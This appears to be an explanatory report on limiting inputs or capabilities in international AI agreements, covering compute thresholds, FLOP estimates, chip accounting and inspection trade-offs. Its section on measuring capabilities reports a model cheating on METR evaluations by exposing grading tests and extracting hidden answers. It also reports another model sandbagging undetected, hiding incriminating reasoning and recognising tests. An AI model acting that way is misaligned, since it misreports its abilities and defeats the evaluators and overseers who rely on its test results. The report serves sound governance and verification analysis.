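# Limiting Inputs or Capabilities in AI Agreements: Verification, Thresholds and Their Limits

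## What an AI agreement can limit

An international agreement on artificial intelligence (AI) is a set of promises between governments about how they and the companies under their jurisdiction will build and use AI systems. Such an agreement can restrain the most powerful systems in two main ways. An *input limit* is a rule on the resources used to build or run AI, such as specialised chips or computation. A *capability limit* is a rule on what a system may be able to do, such as breaking into protected computer networks. The case for input limits is mostly practical, because inspectors can count chips and computation without matching the expertise of the leading laboratories. Critics doubt that limits based on these counts restrain the right systems, or do so for long.

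### How developers build and run a model

The systems in question are mostly large language models and similar programs, which take in text or images and produce text, images or actions on a computer. A model's parameters, often hundreds of billions of numbers, determine how it turns input into output. Developers choose an architecture, which is the structure of the network, and then adjust the parameters in a main training run, or pre-training. During this run, the model predicts the next token (a word or a fragment of one) in a stretch of text, and the training software measures the error and shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that would have reduced it. A large run repeats this over trillions of tokens.

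After pre-training comes post-training, in which developers fine-tune the model on narrower data, teach it to use tools, and apply reinforcement learning, which rewards the model's better attempts. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, an article in *The George Washington Journal of Law & Technology*, describes these steps as using far less computation than pre-training. That description fits early chatbots better than the models of 2026, because developers have since devoted a growing share of their computation to reinforcement learning.

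Running a trained model is called inference. Answering one request takes a tiny fraction of the computation used in training, but a popular model answers so many requests over its lifetime that inference can use several orders of magnitude more computation in total than training did.

All of this runs on logic chips, which do the arithmetic, and memory chips, which hold the numbers. Developers rely on graphics processing units (GPUs) or chips designed for AI, because both do huge numbers of multiplications at once. A data centre supplies thousands of these chips with electricity, cooling and links fast enough for them to work on a single job. Training a large model usually occupies one such cluster for weeks or months. Inference is easier to spread across locations, because each copy of the model can run on its own hardware.

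Drafters are interested in computation because of scaling laws. As developers increase training computation, along with parameters and data, a model's prediction error falls fairly regularly. Its practical abilities also improve, though with occasional jumps that this trend does not predict. Drafters can therefore use the amount of computation as a *proxy* for those abilities, measuring it in their place.

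### Counting the computation

The unit of compute is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is one arithmetic step such as a multiplication or an addition. FLOP/s is the number of FLOP per second, much as a car's speed is the distance it covers per hour. Many writers use "FLOPS" for both, which causes confusion. The totals are so large that people write them as powers of ten, where adding one to the exponent means ten times as many FLOP. *Training compute* is the total FLOP used to produce a model, and *inference compute* is the FLOP needed each time someone uses the finished model.

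There are two standard ways to estimate training compute. One starts from the model:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each training token. To process a token, the network uses each parameter in one multiplication and one addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about four more operations per parameter. For a model with 100 billion parameters (10¹¹) trained on 10 trillion tokens (10¹³), the estimate is 6 × 10¹¹ × 10¹³, or 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. OpenAI's GPT-3 of 2020, with 175 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens, comes out at about 3 × 10²³ FLOP. Some newer designs use only part of their parameters for any one token, so their estimates should use that number, not the total.

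The other estimate starts from the hardware:

training compute ≈ chips × peak FLOP/s per chip × utilisation × seconds

Utilisation is the share of a chip's peak speed that it achieves in practice. Chips fall short of their peak because they spend much of their time waiting for data or for each other. Suppose the developer of the same model used 2,000 Nvidia H100 chips, each with a peak of about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, at 40% utilisation for 87 days (about 7.5 million seconds). Multiplying 2,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 7.5 million again gives 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

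I chose those numbers to agree.

In practice the two estimates differ, mainly because outsiders rarely know the utilisation. The same chips and days give 4.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP at 30% utilisation and 7.5 × 10²⁴ at 50%.

The European Commission (2025) describes both methods in an annex to its guidelines on general-purpose AI models, calling them the "architecture-based" and "hardware-based" approaches. The first requires information that only the developer has, while the second requires the number of chips and how long they were used.

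Inference takes about 2 FLOP per parameter per token, because the parameters don't need adjusting afterwards. A 1,000-token answer from the example model takes about 2 × 10¹⁴ FLOP, not counting the compute for reading the question. Thirty billion such answers take as much compute as the training run. If 100 million users each ask for ten answers a day, they reach that number in a month.

The formulas do not specify which work to count in the total. Most published estimates cover only the final pre-training run, whereas the European Union's AI Act also counts fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic data.

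### Rules on inputs, capabilities and conduct

An input limit in a treaty might read: "No Party shall permit a training run of more than [a stated number of] FLOP on its territory." A breach depends on the amount of computation used in training, regardless of the model's purpose or performance.

A capability limit might read: "No Party shall permit the release of a model that can give a person without scientific training substantial help in making a biological weapon." This clause states the danger directly. To apply it, someone has to decide what "substantial help" means and then test whether a given model provides it.

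A drafter can also regulate conduct, meaning what developers or governments must or must not do, whatever the system's size or ability. For example, a clause might read, "Each Party shall require developers to test every new model for the hazards in Annex A and to report the results within 30 days." Conduct rules can also cover how people use AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that President Trump and President Xi Jinping agreed in November 2026 that humans must always take part in military decisions that use AI. ("SI", for "super intelligence", is the Trump administration's name for AI.) That understanding does not limit which systems either country may build or how much computation it may use.

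Real laws combine tests of inputs and capabilities with rules on conduct. Under the AI Act, a general-purpose model carries "systemic risk" if it has "high-impact capabilities". *EU Commission Publishes Guidelines on General Purpose AI Obligations*, a summary by the law firm Paul, Weiss, explains these as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. This capability test is relative, since the standard rises whenever the leading models improve. As a shortcut, the Act also uses an input, presuming systemic risk when training compute exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP. Developers of models with systemic risk must then follow a set of conduct rules.

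### Duties and bans

A *compute threshold* is an amount of computation above which a duty or a ban applies. The European threshold triggers a duty. Developers must notify the Commission's AI Office within two weeks of reaching it, according to WilmerHale's *European Commission Issues Guidelines for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), but they may continue with the model. A treaty could set a ban at the same threshold, and an error would then have quite different consequences.

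If a reporting threshold covers a harmless model, the developer loses some time and money on paperwork and tests, but if a ban covers it, nobody gets the model. A ban also gives developers a much stronger reason to undercount their compute, and it makes accurate measurement more important. With a ban at 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, the example run above would be legal at 30% utilisation and illegal at 40%. A developer unsure whether a run exceeds a reporting threshold can simply file the report.

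*The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* recommends the milder use of a threshold, as a filter to identify models for closer scrutiny. This is sensible for a domestic regulator, who can follow up with questions, tests and orders. Following up is harder between rival states, which gives a drafter some reason to consider a ban based on the threshold alone.

### The situation in late 2026

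Compute thresholds already exist in domestic law. The first to take effect anywhere was in President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023, which Trump revoked on returning to office. California's governor vetoed Senate Bill 1047, which included a compute threshold, but in 2025 the state enacted a successor, Senate Bill 53, which also uses training compute to define the models it covers. The European Union adopted the AI Act in June 2024, and PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* gives August 2026 as the date from which the AI Office has full enforcement powers. The California and EU thresholds trigger duties but do not cap compute.

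No binding treaty limits AI inputs or capabilities. The closest thing to a negotiation is the early contact between the United States and China. China's commerce ministry said the two countries held their first dialogue on AI in September 2026, as part of their trade talks (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). After a summit later that month, the White House announced a regular dialogue, with the next meeting by November, and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that nobody had made clear which incidents would qualify.

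Even this modest arrangement needs rules that do not yet exist. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that both governments would first have to make their companies report serious incidents, and then agree on a threshold for telling each other about them. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations thought that the September results might already be close to the most that relations between the two countries would allow.

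The November talks between Trump and Xi produced little that someone drafting an agreement could use. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had expected the two sides to share practices for testing advanced models before release. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) carried the Chinese account, in which Xi called for closer coordination against AI safety risks and for AI to remain under human control. Trump told reporters the next day that the two had agreed on "joint guardrails", but KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) found no details of what these would contain or when the two governments would negotiate them. Trump had also declared his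 opposition to "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, which is another reason not to read much into the word "guardrails". The understanding that humans should stay in charge of military AI comes from a television interview with Bessent and appears in no written statement from the talks. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* pointed out that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance with it.

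The United States restricts one input, advanced chips, through export controls. On 16 November the US Commerce Department tightened China's access to these chips, including those in overseas data centres that Chinese customers rent, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans*. China objected. The controls are a unilateral policy towards China, and they do not limit how much computation American laboratories can buy and use.

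Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September 2026. The voluntary accord covers company conduct: internal controls, audits and board oversight. In Homeland Security Newswire's *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, a former official of the US committee that screens foreign investment objected that the wording is unenforceable, because the signatories only "believe" that each company "should" adopt the controls. On 3 December the companies accepted some deadlines. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) lists an external auditor by the end of the year and minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027. These steps may improve safety practice, but they do not limit computation or capability.

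### The drafter's question

A limit in an AI agreement must be one that rival states can verify and that will still restrain dangerous systems some years later. Training compute is the leading candidate, but it faces two objections. Algorithmic progress, meaning better methods and data, lets developers reach the same capability with less computation, so a fixed limit permits more capable systems over time. Training compute is also a poor measure of danger. Even the European Commission, which relies on it, calls it an "imperfect proxy for generality and capabilities" (quoted in Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*).

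## What a verifier must be able to do under each kind of limit

A *verifier* is the state, body or inspector that checks whether a party is keeping an agreement. Supporters of input limits think that a verifier needs less skill to check how much computation a developer has used than to find out what the resulting model can do. Their argument runs as follows:

1. No developer can build a leading AI model without a very large amount of computation.
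2. That computation takes place on physical chips, which fill large buildings, draw a lot of electricity and come from a few factories.
3. Inspectors can count the chips and the hours they work.
4. They can do so before a training run ends, while there is still time to stop it.
5. A model's capabilities become known only after training, and only to people who are skilled at testing such models.
6. An input limit is therefore easier to verify than a capability limit.

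Most of these premises appear in *Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief by the independent scientists of the UN Scientific Advisory Board. According to the board, the computation needed to train leading models has doubled about every six months for a decade, and a single company, TSMC of Taiwan, makes about 90% of the most advanced AI chips. Data and algorithms are far harder to restrict, because anyone who has them can copy them. The board also supports the fifth premise, saying that even developers struggle to verify many properties of their own models, since nobody can yet read a model's inner workings reliably enough to convince an outsider. *Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, adds that all AI has to run on hardware, so rules on chips should stay relevant even if methods change. But it also notes that the most powerful consumer graphics cards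 are nearly as capable as specialised AI chips.

The third premise is the weakest. Inspectors can count chips and hours, but the usual input limit applies to the computation in a single training run, and a chip looks the same from outside whether it is training a forbidden model or answering customers' questions. The fifth premise is slightly too strong, because developers can test saved copies of a model partway through training. The conclusion is also modest, since a limit that is easy to verify may still restrain the wrong systems.

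### Two clauses for one aim

Suppose two rival governments want to ensure that no new model can carry out AI research unaided, because they fear such a model would design its successors faster than anyone could assess them. OpenAI already tracks a similar ability, "AI self-improvement", under its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on dangerous capabilities. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that none of the three GPT-5.6 models reached "High", the lower of the framework's two thresholds.

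An input clause for this aim might read: "No Party shall permit anyone on its territory to train a model using more than N FLOP in total." A capability clause might read: "No Party shall permit anyone on its territory to train a model that can complete, without human help, at least half of the AI research projects in Annex B, each of which takes an experienced researcher one month."

| | Input clause | Capability clause |
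|---|---|---|
| What the verifier must see | The number and type of chips, the hours they worked, and enough about the work to tell training from permitted uses | The model's best performance on month-long research projects |
| When | From the installation of the chips until the end of each run | After training, or on saved copies during it, and again after any major upgrade |
| With what access | Entry to data centres, power and network records, samples of declared work | The model without its safety restrictions, its written reasoning, the developer's best test settings, and proof that this is the right model |
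| By whom | Hardware inspectors and accountants, with some machine-learning engineers for the samples | Specialists in testing leading models, and researchers who can judge the projects |

The input clause achieves the aim only if no model trained with N FLOP or less can do AI research by itself. Whoever chooses N has to make that judgement, but inspectors don't have to repeat it at every site.

Timing is the clearest advantage of the input clause. When a test reveals a breach of the capability clause, the forbidden model already exists. The developer can copy it, and may have started using it for research weeks earlier. A breach of the input clause takes time to build up. If N is 10²⁶ FLOP, for illustration, a site with 20,000 H100 chips would need 58 days to reach the limit at peak speed, and about 145 days at 40% utilisation. An inspector who knows only the number and type of chips can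 therefore be sure that nobody using that site alone will finish a forbidden run within eight weeks of starting it.

### Measuring what a model can do

For the capability clause, a verifier could borrow the "50% time horizon" measure from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. A model with a horizon of ten hours succeeds at about half of the tasks that would take a person ten hours. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) explains that the horizon does not describe how long a model can keep working. One month of full-time work is about 170 hours, so the clause above roughly bans a horizon of 170 hours or more. METR's tasks come from software development, so even a good measurement would be only a proxy for research ability.

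In June 2026 METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, then OpenAI's strongest model, and could not settle on a number because the model cheated so often. In one task, it hid code in its intermediate submissions that exposed the tests METR was going to use to grade it. In another, it extracted hidden source code that gave away the expected answer. METR detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same software, and the estimate changed enormously with the way it scored these attempts:

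| METR's treatment of cheating | Estimated 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval | Under a limit of 170 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counts it as failure (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | Legal |
| Discards the attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | Unclear |
| Counts it as success | Over 270 hours | – | Forbidden |

The highest estimate is about 24 times the lowest. The interval in the middle row runs from less than two working days to more than five years of full-time work. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* notes that the standard method puts the model roughly level with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and below its Claude Mythos. The choice of scoring rule therefore also affects which company appears closest to a limit. METR does not consider any of the three figures robust.

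A treaty could fix the scoring rule in advance, but the parties would then argue about which attempts were cheating. METR believes the amount of cheating depends partly on the prompts and the wording of the instructions.

METR still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol would not enable fully automated AI research, based on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and other test results that OpenAI had shared. Relying on shared results is reasonable for an evaluator on good terms with the developer, but a rival government would have to trust figures from the party it was inspecting.

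It is also hard to imagine rivals giving each other the access METR needed. OpenAI provided the final model, a "railfree" version (presumably one without the usual safety restrictions), the model's raw *chain of thought* (the reasoning it writes out before answering), and a guide to setting up the tests. In return, METR signed a non-disclosure agreement and let OpenAI review its post before publication. METR says it did not change any conclusions as a result. It still warned readers against treating the evaluation as formal oversight, because OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions about risk that relied on non-public information. A treaty verifier would want at least as much access and could not let the inspected party block its conclusions in this way.

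A model's score can also change a lot when testers change only the set-up. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives an example, although ARC-AGI-3 doesn't test research ability. It is a collection of puzzle games in which players have to work out the rules for themselves. ARC Prize, which runs the test, used two *harnesses*, the software that presents a task to a model, passes on its moves and manages its memory. Astra's best score was 62.7% with the Standard harness, which carries forward only the notes that the model chooses to keep, and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness, which also preserves the model's private reasoning between moves and condenses long histories. Scores also depended heavily on how much reasoning the testers allowed, and went as low as 17.5% with the Standard harness.

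ARC Prize uses the Standard harness to compare models from different companies on equal terms, and the Provider Adapter harness to see how well a model performs with the features its developer designed for it. A treaty verifier would need the second kind of result, because a developer doing forbidden research would use those features. The two kinds are easy to confuse. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that a widely quoted comparison, which TNW had also published, set Astra's 99.9% against GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% even though the scores came from different harnesses. With the Standard harness for both models, Astra scores 62.7% and GPT-5.6 Sol scores 7.8%.

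Getting a model to show its best performance is called *elicitation*, and the developer usually has an advantage at it. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes raising GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3% with two settings that the company already used in its products. Its staff had investigated because the low score did not fit what they knew about the model. A foreign inspector would have lacked that knowledge and might have accepted the 13.3%. OpenAI also had a commercial reason to correct a score that was too low, but it would have had a strong reason not to report the problem if its model had been close to a treaty limit.

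A model may also do worse in a test than it could, which researchers call *sandbagging*. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra could sandbag without detection when testers pushed it to evade monitoring. Astra also has more control over its chain of thought than GPT-5.6 Sol had, and is less likely to write anything incriminating there. OpenAI stresses that the finding comes largely from tests in which it instructed the model to evade its monitors, and that Astra is less likely than its predecessor to break safety restrictions overall. This does little to reassure a foreign inspector, because a government hiding a forbidden model could give the same instruction.

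Models sometimes recognise that they are being tested and may behave differently as a result. The news site Forkast reports that Apollo Research, an organisation that studies deceptive behaviour in AI, found signs of such awareness in 41.1% of Astra's samples at high reasoning effort. METR also saw a lot of reasoning about the test environment in GPT-5.6 Sol. METR was somewhat reassured that the model's bad behaviour was obvious enough for OpenAI to catch and report. A later model with a much cleaner record might worry METR more, because it could have learned to avoid detection. To rule that out, evaluators would need deep access to a developer's internal systems, which normal pre-release testing does not give them.

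A verifier must first know that it is testing the right model. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, suggest using a *trusted execution environment*, a protected part of a chip that runs only code both sides have approved and keeps each side's secrets from the other. It could confirm that the model being tested is the same one the developer trained or uses, but it can't improve the test. Scher and Thiergart work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wrote a plain-language version of their report in March 2026. In that *Summary*, MIRI judged that AI capabilities were still outpacing evaluators' ability to test them.

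Harack and colleagues advise states to keep parts of their test suites secret so that developers cannot prepare for them. But Annex B would then include projects that the inspected party had never seen, and a government would have to accept a finding of breach based on them.

Most of these problems, apart from the scoring of cheating, make a model look weaker than it is. If a model completes the projects without cheating, the verifier has proved a breach. If it fails, the testers may have used the wrong settings or the model may have held back. The verifier can therefore catch some violations but can't be confident that there are none.

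### Counting chips and checking their work

Verification of the input clause starts with an inventory. Inspectors visit a data centre, count the chips, examine them for tampering and install cameras to check that none leave. Scher and Thiergart think governments could start doing this immediately if they agreed to let inspectors in. The inspectors would have to recognise different chips and keep careful accounts, but they would not need to know how to train a model. (Finding data centres that nobody has declared is a separate job.)

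For a small site, the chip inventory may be enough to verify compliance. An H100 at 40% utilisation performs 1.44 × 10¹⁸ FLOP an hour, so a run that reaches a limit of 10²⁶ FLOP takes about 69 million chip-hours. A site with 10,000 H100s has only 43 million chip-hours available in 180 days, so at that utilisation it cannot break the limit by itself in that period. A site with 200,000 H100s has 864 million, and its owner would have to account for about 92% of those chip-hours before inspectors could rule out a forbidden run.

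In what Scher and Thiergart call "compute accounting", the owner keeps a register of what the chips did, the verifier checks it, and the unexplained chip-hours must be too few to have allowed a violation. The accounting has to cover many sites together, because several small data centres can work on one model. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) cites start-ups that have trained models with up to 10 billion parameters across continents, over ordinary internet connections. Scher and Thiergart warn that verifiers may have to monitor fairly small sites for this reason.

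Power and network records can help confirm the register. A large training run draws a lot of power for a long time and usually moves large amounts of data between chips. An electrical engineer can read the meters, but power use alone does not distinguish AI training from other heavy computing, such as a climate simulation. Ansari found no published figures on how often this method would raise false alarms. Researchers have trained software to recognise AI training from such records with 95% accuracy across ten model designs, but nobody has systematically tested it against operators who disguise their work. Disguise looks feasible. The machines in INTELLECT-1, a distributed training project, synchronised only once every 38 minutes, so their network traffic would not have looked like that of a normal run.

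Reinforcement learning makes the records even harder to interpret, because the model attempts each task a huge number of times, and those attempts are inference. To tell it apart from a busy commercial service, a verifier needs someone who understands modern training.

Scher and Thiergart propose a way to avoid some of this interpretation. A data centre could divide its chips into groups of, say, 128, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones to the outside. The slow connections could carry text to and from users but not the much larger flow of data that training normally requires. Inspectors would then mainly need to check the wiring and watch for changes. Ansari is sceptical of such restrictions because newer training methods need far less communication between chips.

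The most demanding check is to re-run samples of the declared work. During training, the developer regularly saves a snapshot of the model's parameters and a record of the data used since the previous snapshot. It also gives the verifier a *cryptographic commitment* to these files, a short string of characters that doesn't reveal their contents but would expose any later change. The verifier picks a few stretches of the run. In a data centre that both sides trust, engineers load the snapshot from the start of each stretch, repeat the training and compare the result with the next snapshot. If they match, the chips probably did what the developer declared.

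These engineers must be able to run an unfamiliar training program and judge whether small numerical differences have an innocent explanation. They also need the trusted data centre, which does not exist yet.

The case for input limits is therefore strong when verifiers count chips and weaker when they must tell permitted from forbidden computation. Even so, re-running samples is easier than testing capabilities, because verifiers only have to check whether a computation matches its description. They do not need to know how to get the best performance out of the model, so competent machine-learning engineers from outside the leading laboratories should be able to do this work.

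The input clause also gives developers more reason to cooperate with the verifier. A developer that refuses to explain its chip-hours leaves a gap in its accounts, which the verifier can treat as a possible breach. Under the capability clause, a developer that gives the testers no help is likely to get a lower score, which is what it wants.

Drafters still need expert knowledge of the leading models to choose N for the input clause. They have to estimate how much training compute a model would need before it could do research alone, and they face the same measurement problems. But each government can work with its own models and developers, who have less reason to hide anything from it than from a foreign inspector.

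### Which tools are ready

Regulators have little experience independently checking computation. According to Ansari, the EU, the United States and the United Kingdom have all relied on figures that developers report, and none has set up a technical way to check them.

Ansari rated 20 mechanisms for monitoring, verifying or enforcing rules on AI hardware, using a scale from "currently deployable" to "speculative". Many of the mechanisms that suit a domestic regulator already exist or nearly do. For example, cloud companies keep billing records that show who used which chips and for how long, and they can close a customer's account. Ansari's central finding is that the mechanisms most necessary for a treaty between many states are also the least mature.

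Two of the important ones for a treaty are exceptions. Governments can already inspect sites in person, and can monitor chip factories and restrict the equipment that goes into them. Four others still require research and development:

- meters on the chips that count FLOP
- cryptographic proof of how a developer trained a model
- a secure processor beside each AI chip that keeps a record of its work
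- switches that disable a chip when its licence runs out

The most speculative proposal, which has no prototype, is a system in which a large run can start only after several governments have cryptographically approved it.

Some of the parts are already on the market, but they do not yet meet a treaty's needs. The H100 has counters that track FLOP, but Nvidia built them to find faults, and the owner can access them through the chip's software. The H100 also has a trusted execution environment, but according to Ansari, this does not yet work across many chips, and a large training run uses thousands.

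Ansari cites estimates that developing metering and similar features on the chips themselves would take 18 months to four years, and that it would take another four years for enough of the world's chips to have them. If work began in January 2027, the new chips would become widespread sometime between mid-2032 and the start of 2035. Ansari expects today's concentration of chip-making, which would let a few governments insist on such features, to last until somewhere between 2032 and 2036. Because these periods overlap, there is little room for delay.

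The mechanisms do not have to be unbreakable. A state with a specialist laboratory could break into individual chips, but hardly into thousands. Ansari thinks it is enough if tampering leaves traces that inspectors can find later. A hidden flaw introduced at the factory would be more serious, because it could affect every chip in a production run.

These ratings are one author's reading of the published literature, and secret work may be further along. Harack and colleagues agree that states cannot verify rules about data-centre computation today, but they expect this to become possible after five years of serious effort, even assuming that developers can easily spread training across sites and that algorithms improve quickly. They are optimistic partly because they would also consider putting verification hardware in the network instead of on the AI chips. Such devices do not need the most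 advanced factories, and engineers might design, build and install them within months. Among the experts the UN Scientific Advisory Board consulted, the most optimistic thought verification hardware that would work between states would take two years and tens of millions of dollars, and the most pessimistic thought it was impossible.

### What inspections give away

Governments that want an agreement before the hardware is ready can give inspectors more access instead, as Scher and Thiergart suggest. States may refuse because inspections also create opportunities for spying, as Daley explains in the defence and strategy magazine War on the Rocks in August 2026. Daley cites early 1963, when the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. The ban would need inspections because seismologists could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake.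 Khrushchev offered three inspections a year and the United States wanted seven. Each number was a political judgement about how much uncertainty was acceptable. The treaty the two countries signed later that year left out underground tests.

Daley expects the same difficulty with AI, and considers an agreement under which the United States and China would declare and monitor all training runs above a certain size. To check that a run stayed below the threshold, a monitor might ask for chip inventories, details of how the chips connect, network traffic and information about the training itself. The monitor could also use these to learn how quickly the other country can mobilise its computing power, where the bottlenecks are, which sites do national-security work and how a leading laboratory organises its training. Each added measure of assurance can expose more of this, but withholding information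 leaves more doubt about compliance.

Verifying an input limit exposes different secrets from verifying a capability limit. Under an input limit, a chip count mainly reveals capacity, but re-running a sample brings a developer's code and data into a building that its rival helped to secure. The parties can begin with the less sensitive checks and decide later how much further to go. Under a capability limit, inspectors must examine the model itself, the most valuable item, from the start.

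Daley argues that better technology does not fully solve the problem, because the AI tools that help a monitor spot a forbidden run can also extract secrets from harmless-looking data. A series of bare confirmations that a laboratory has kept to the limit could show how often it runs experiments. Combined with satellite images, power use and job advertisements, these confirmations could reveal when its next model is due. A government also has to consider what a rival with stronger AI might learn from the same records in a few years.

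Daley proposes a safeguard called "filterability", which means that a monitoring system should separate evidence of compliance from everything else and let the inspected country check what the monitors collected, kept and passed on. Daley says it is still "conjecture" whether anyone can build such a system for leading AI data centres and make it hold up against a determined state.

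## Choosing which input to limit

How much an inspector gets to see depends largely on which input the parties limit. Training compute is the number of chips multiplied by their speed and the time they run. An agreement can limit the chips a country makes or owns, the number of chips in one cluster, the FLOP in one training run, or the share of a developer's computation that goes into AI research. A limit on a country's chips is the coarsest option. Inspectors can count chips like any other factory product, but the limit also restricts hospitals that use them to read scans. A limit on AI research would not affect those hospitals, but verifying it requires finding out what each chip in a laboratory is working on.

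| Limit on | What the verifier counts | What it stops | What it leaves free | Lawful use it burdens | How far the verifier must look inside |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip production and ownership | Chips leaving the factories, and who holds them | Growth in total computation | Any use of existing chips, including one enormous training run | Almost all use of AI | Not at all: sales records and site visits are enough |
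| Cluster size | Chips with fast links between them | Quick training of a very large model | Slow runs, runs across several sites, small experiments | Large commercial data centres, some scientific computing | The wiring and the network traffic |
| FLOP in one training run | The computation behind each model | The largest models | Experiments, medium-sized runs, all use of finished models | The few developers who train at that scale | Enough of each job to recognise training and connect the parts of a run |
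| Share of compute spent on AI research | Chip-hours, sorted by purpose | Much of the work on better models and methods | Service to customers, growth in the total | Research with mixed purposes, including safety research | The purpose of every sizeable job |

### Chips and clusters

Choussat and Khoja (2026), in *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are*, describe how to count the world's AI chips with existing technology. The leading producers would hand over their production and sales records. Inspectors would compare these with the chips that known projects declare, then check satellite images and electricity use to look for any missing chips.

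Even outsiders can roughly count AI chips. *Data Insights*, from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, estimates that Broadcom shipped 2 million H100-equivalents of TPUs (Google's AI chips) in the third quarter of 2026, double the previous quarter. An *H100-equivalent* is the amount of hardware that matches one Nvidia H100 in performance, so the count depends on which kind of performance is compared. Epoch AI also found that the capacity to run AI agents, which carry out long tasks on their own, grew 4.6 times in a year, while capacity in plain arithmetic grew 2.6 times. A treaty that froze arithmetic capacity could still let the capacity to run agents grow.

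A limit on the number of chips a country may own does little to stop it from training any particular model. If a treaty allowed a country one million H100-equivalents, its government could put them all on one training run and, at 40% utilisation, reach 10²⁶ FLOP in about three days. To make that run take a year, the treaty would have to cap the country at about 8,000 H100-equivalents, which would end most commercial use of AI there.

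A cut in chip production would place a large burden on users other than the leading AI developers. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10% to 15% of the world's operational AI compute at the end of 2025, and that the five best-resourced developers together probably used less than half. A cut at that time would therefore have fallen mostly on other users. The five developers' share may have risen since, because OpenAI and Anthropic have been adding compute faster than the world as a whole. In *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?*, the blogger felipecalerof makes the same objection to moratoriums on data centres, arguing that they would hold back useful, low-risk programs such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins.

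Who owns chips is also a poor guide to who uses them. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) separates ownership from use because some developers mainly rent their chips. Epoch AI reports that SpaceX now rents capacity to both Anthropic and Google. A limit on what each developer owns would miss rented chips, so the rule has to cover whoever uses them. Inspectors therefore need rental contracts as well as sales records, some of them from countries outside the agreement. War on the Rocks' *Proving the Negative* notes that even a deal between only the United States and China would depend on the other states that host chips and cloud services.

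Limiting compute is also politically awkward. The UN Scientific Advisory Board points out that export controls have already made compute a contested subject, and China could easily see a treaty limit on chips as another form of those controls.

A limit on cluster size is somewhat better targeted. A country could own many chips but could not connect too many of them for a single job, which would restrict how fast anyone could train a large model. With a cap of 10,000 H100-equivalents, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP would take 289 days at 40% utilisation. Inspectors would mainly check chips and cables, as they would for the 128-chip groups that Scher and Thiergart proposed, which are the strictest form of cluster limit.

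Distributed training undermines a limit on cluster size. Twenty sites of around 5,000 chips each, the size Scher and Thiergart give as an example, hold about 100,000 chips in total. A cluster limit also does very little to restrict research, because a developer can run thousands of small experiments on thousands of small clusters.

### The single training run

Most existing thresholds are based on the FLOP used to train one model, and this is the limit people usually have in mind when they talk about capping AI. It is attractive because it burdens almost nobody. A bank or a university that uses AI will never come near 10²⁶ FLOP in one run. The drafters of an agreement would separately have to define what counts towards a run's total.

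But a leading developer uses only a small part of its research compute for the final training run. Epoch AI found this at OpenAI and at two Chinese developers, Z.ai and MiniMax. felipecalerof puts the share at about 10%, but warns that the number rests mainly on one estimate for one laboratory in one year. If the figure is roughly right, a cap on run size leaves nine-tenths of research compute free for experiments, trial runs and synthetic data. Developers find most of their better methods through this work, and those methods make every later run more productive.

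The cap would slow this research a little. As felipecalerof says, some methods only work at scale, and a lab cannot test a new way of training leading models without training something close to one. No number of experiments on models the size of GPT-2, from 2019, would have led to today's reasoning models.

Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, object to rules that apply to one model at a time for a different reason. Powerful systems now combine several models with other software, and their abilities depend increasingly on that software and on the computing power used to run them. A developer could keep every model below the cap and still combine these parts into a more dangerous system.

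### The share spent on research

Ball and Ramakrishnan would regulate the developer as a whole, as American law does with banks and insurers, whose risky products also change too fast to regulate one by one. They do not propose a cap on research compute, but such a cap follows similar logic because it applies to all of a developer's research, however many runs that involves, and does not restrict the rest of its business. Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, want any slowdown to work roughly this way. If automated AI research became too dangerous, companies would move resources from the riskiest research into safety work or wider use of existing AI. They regard broad bans on new data centres as the kind of badly reasoned policy that a political backlash might produce.

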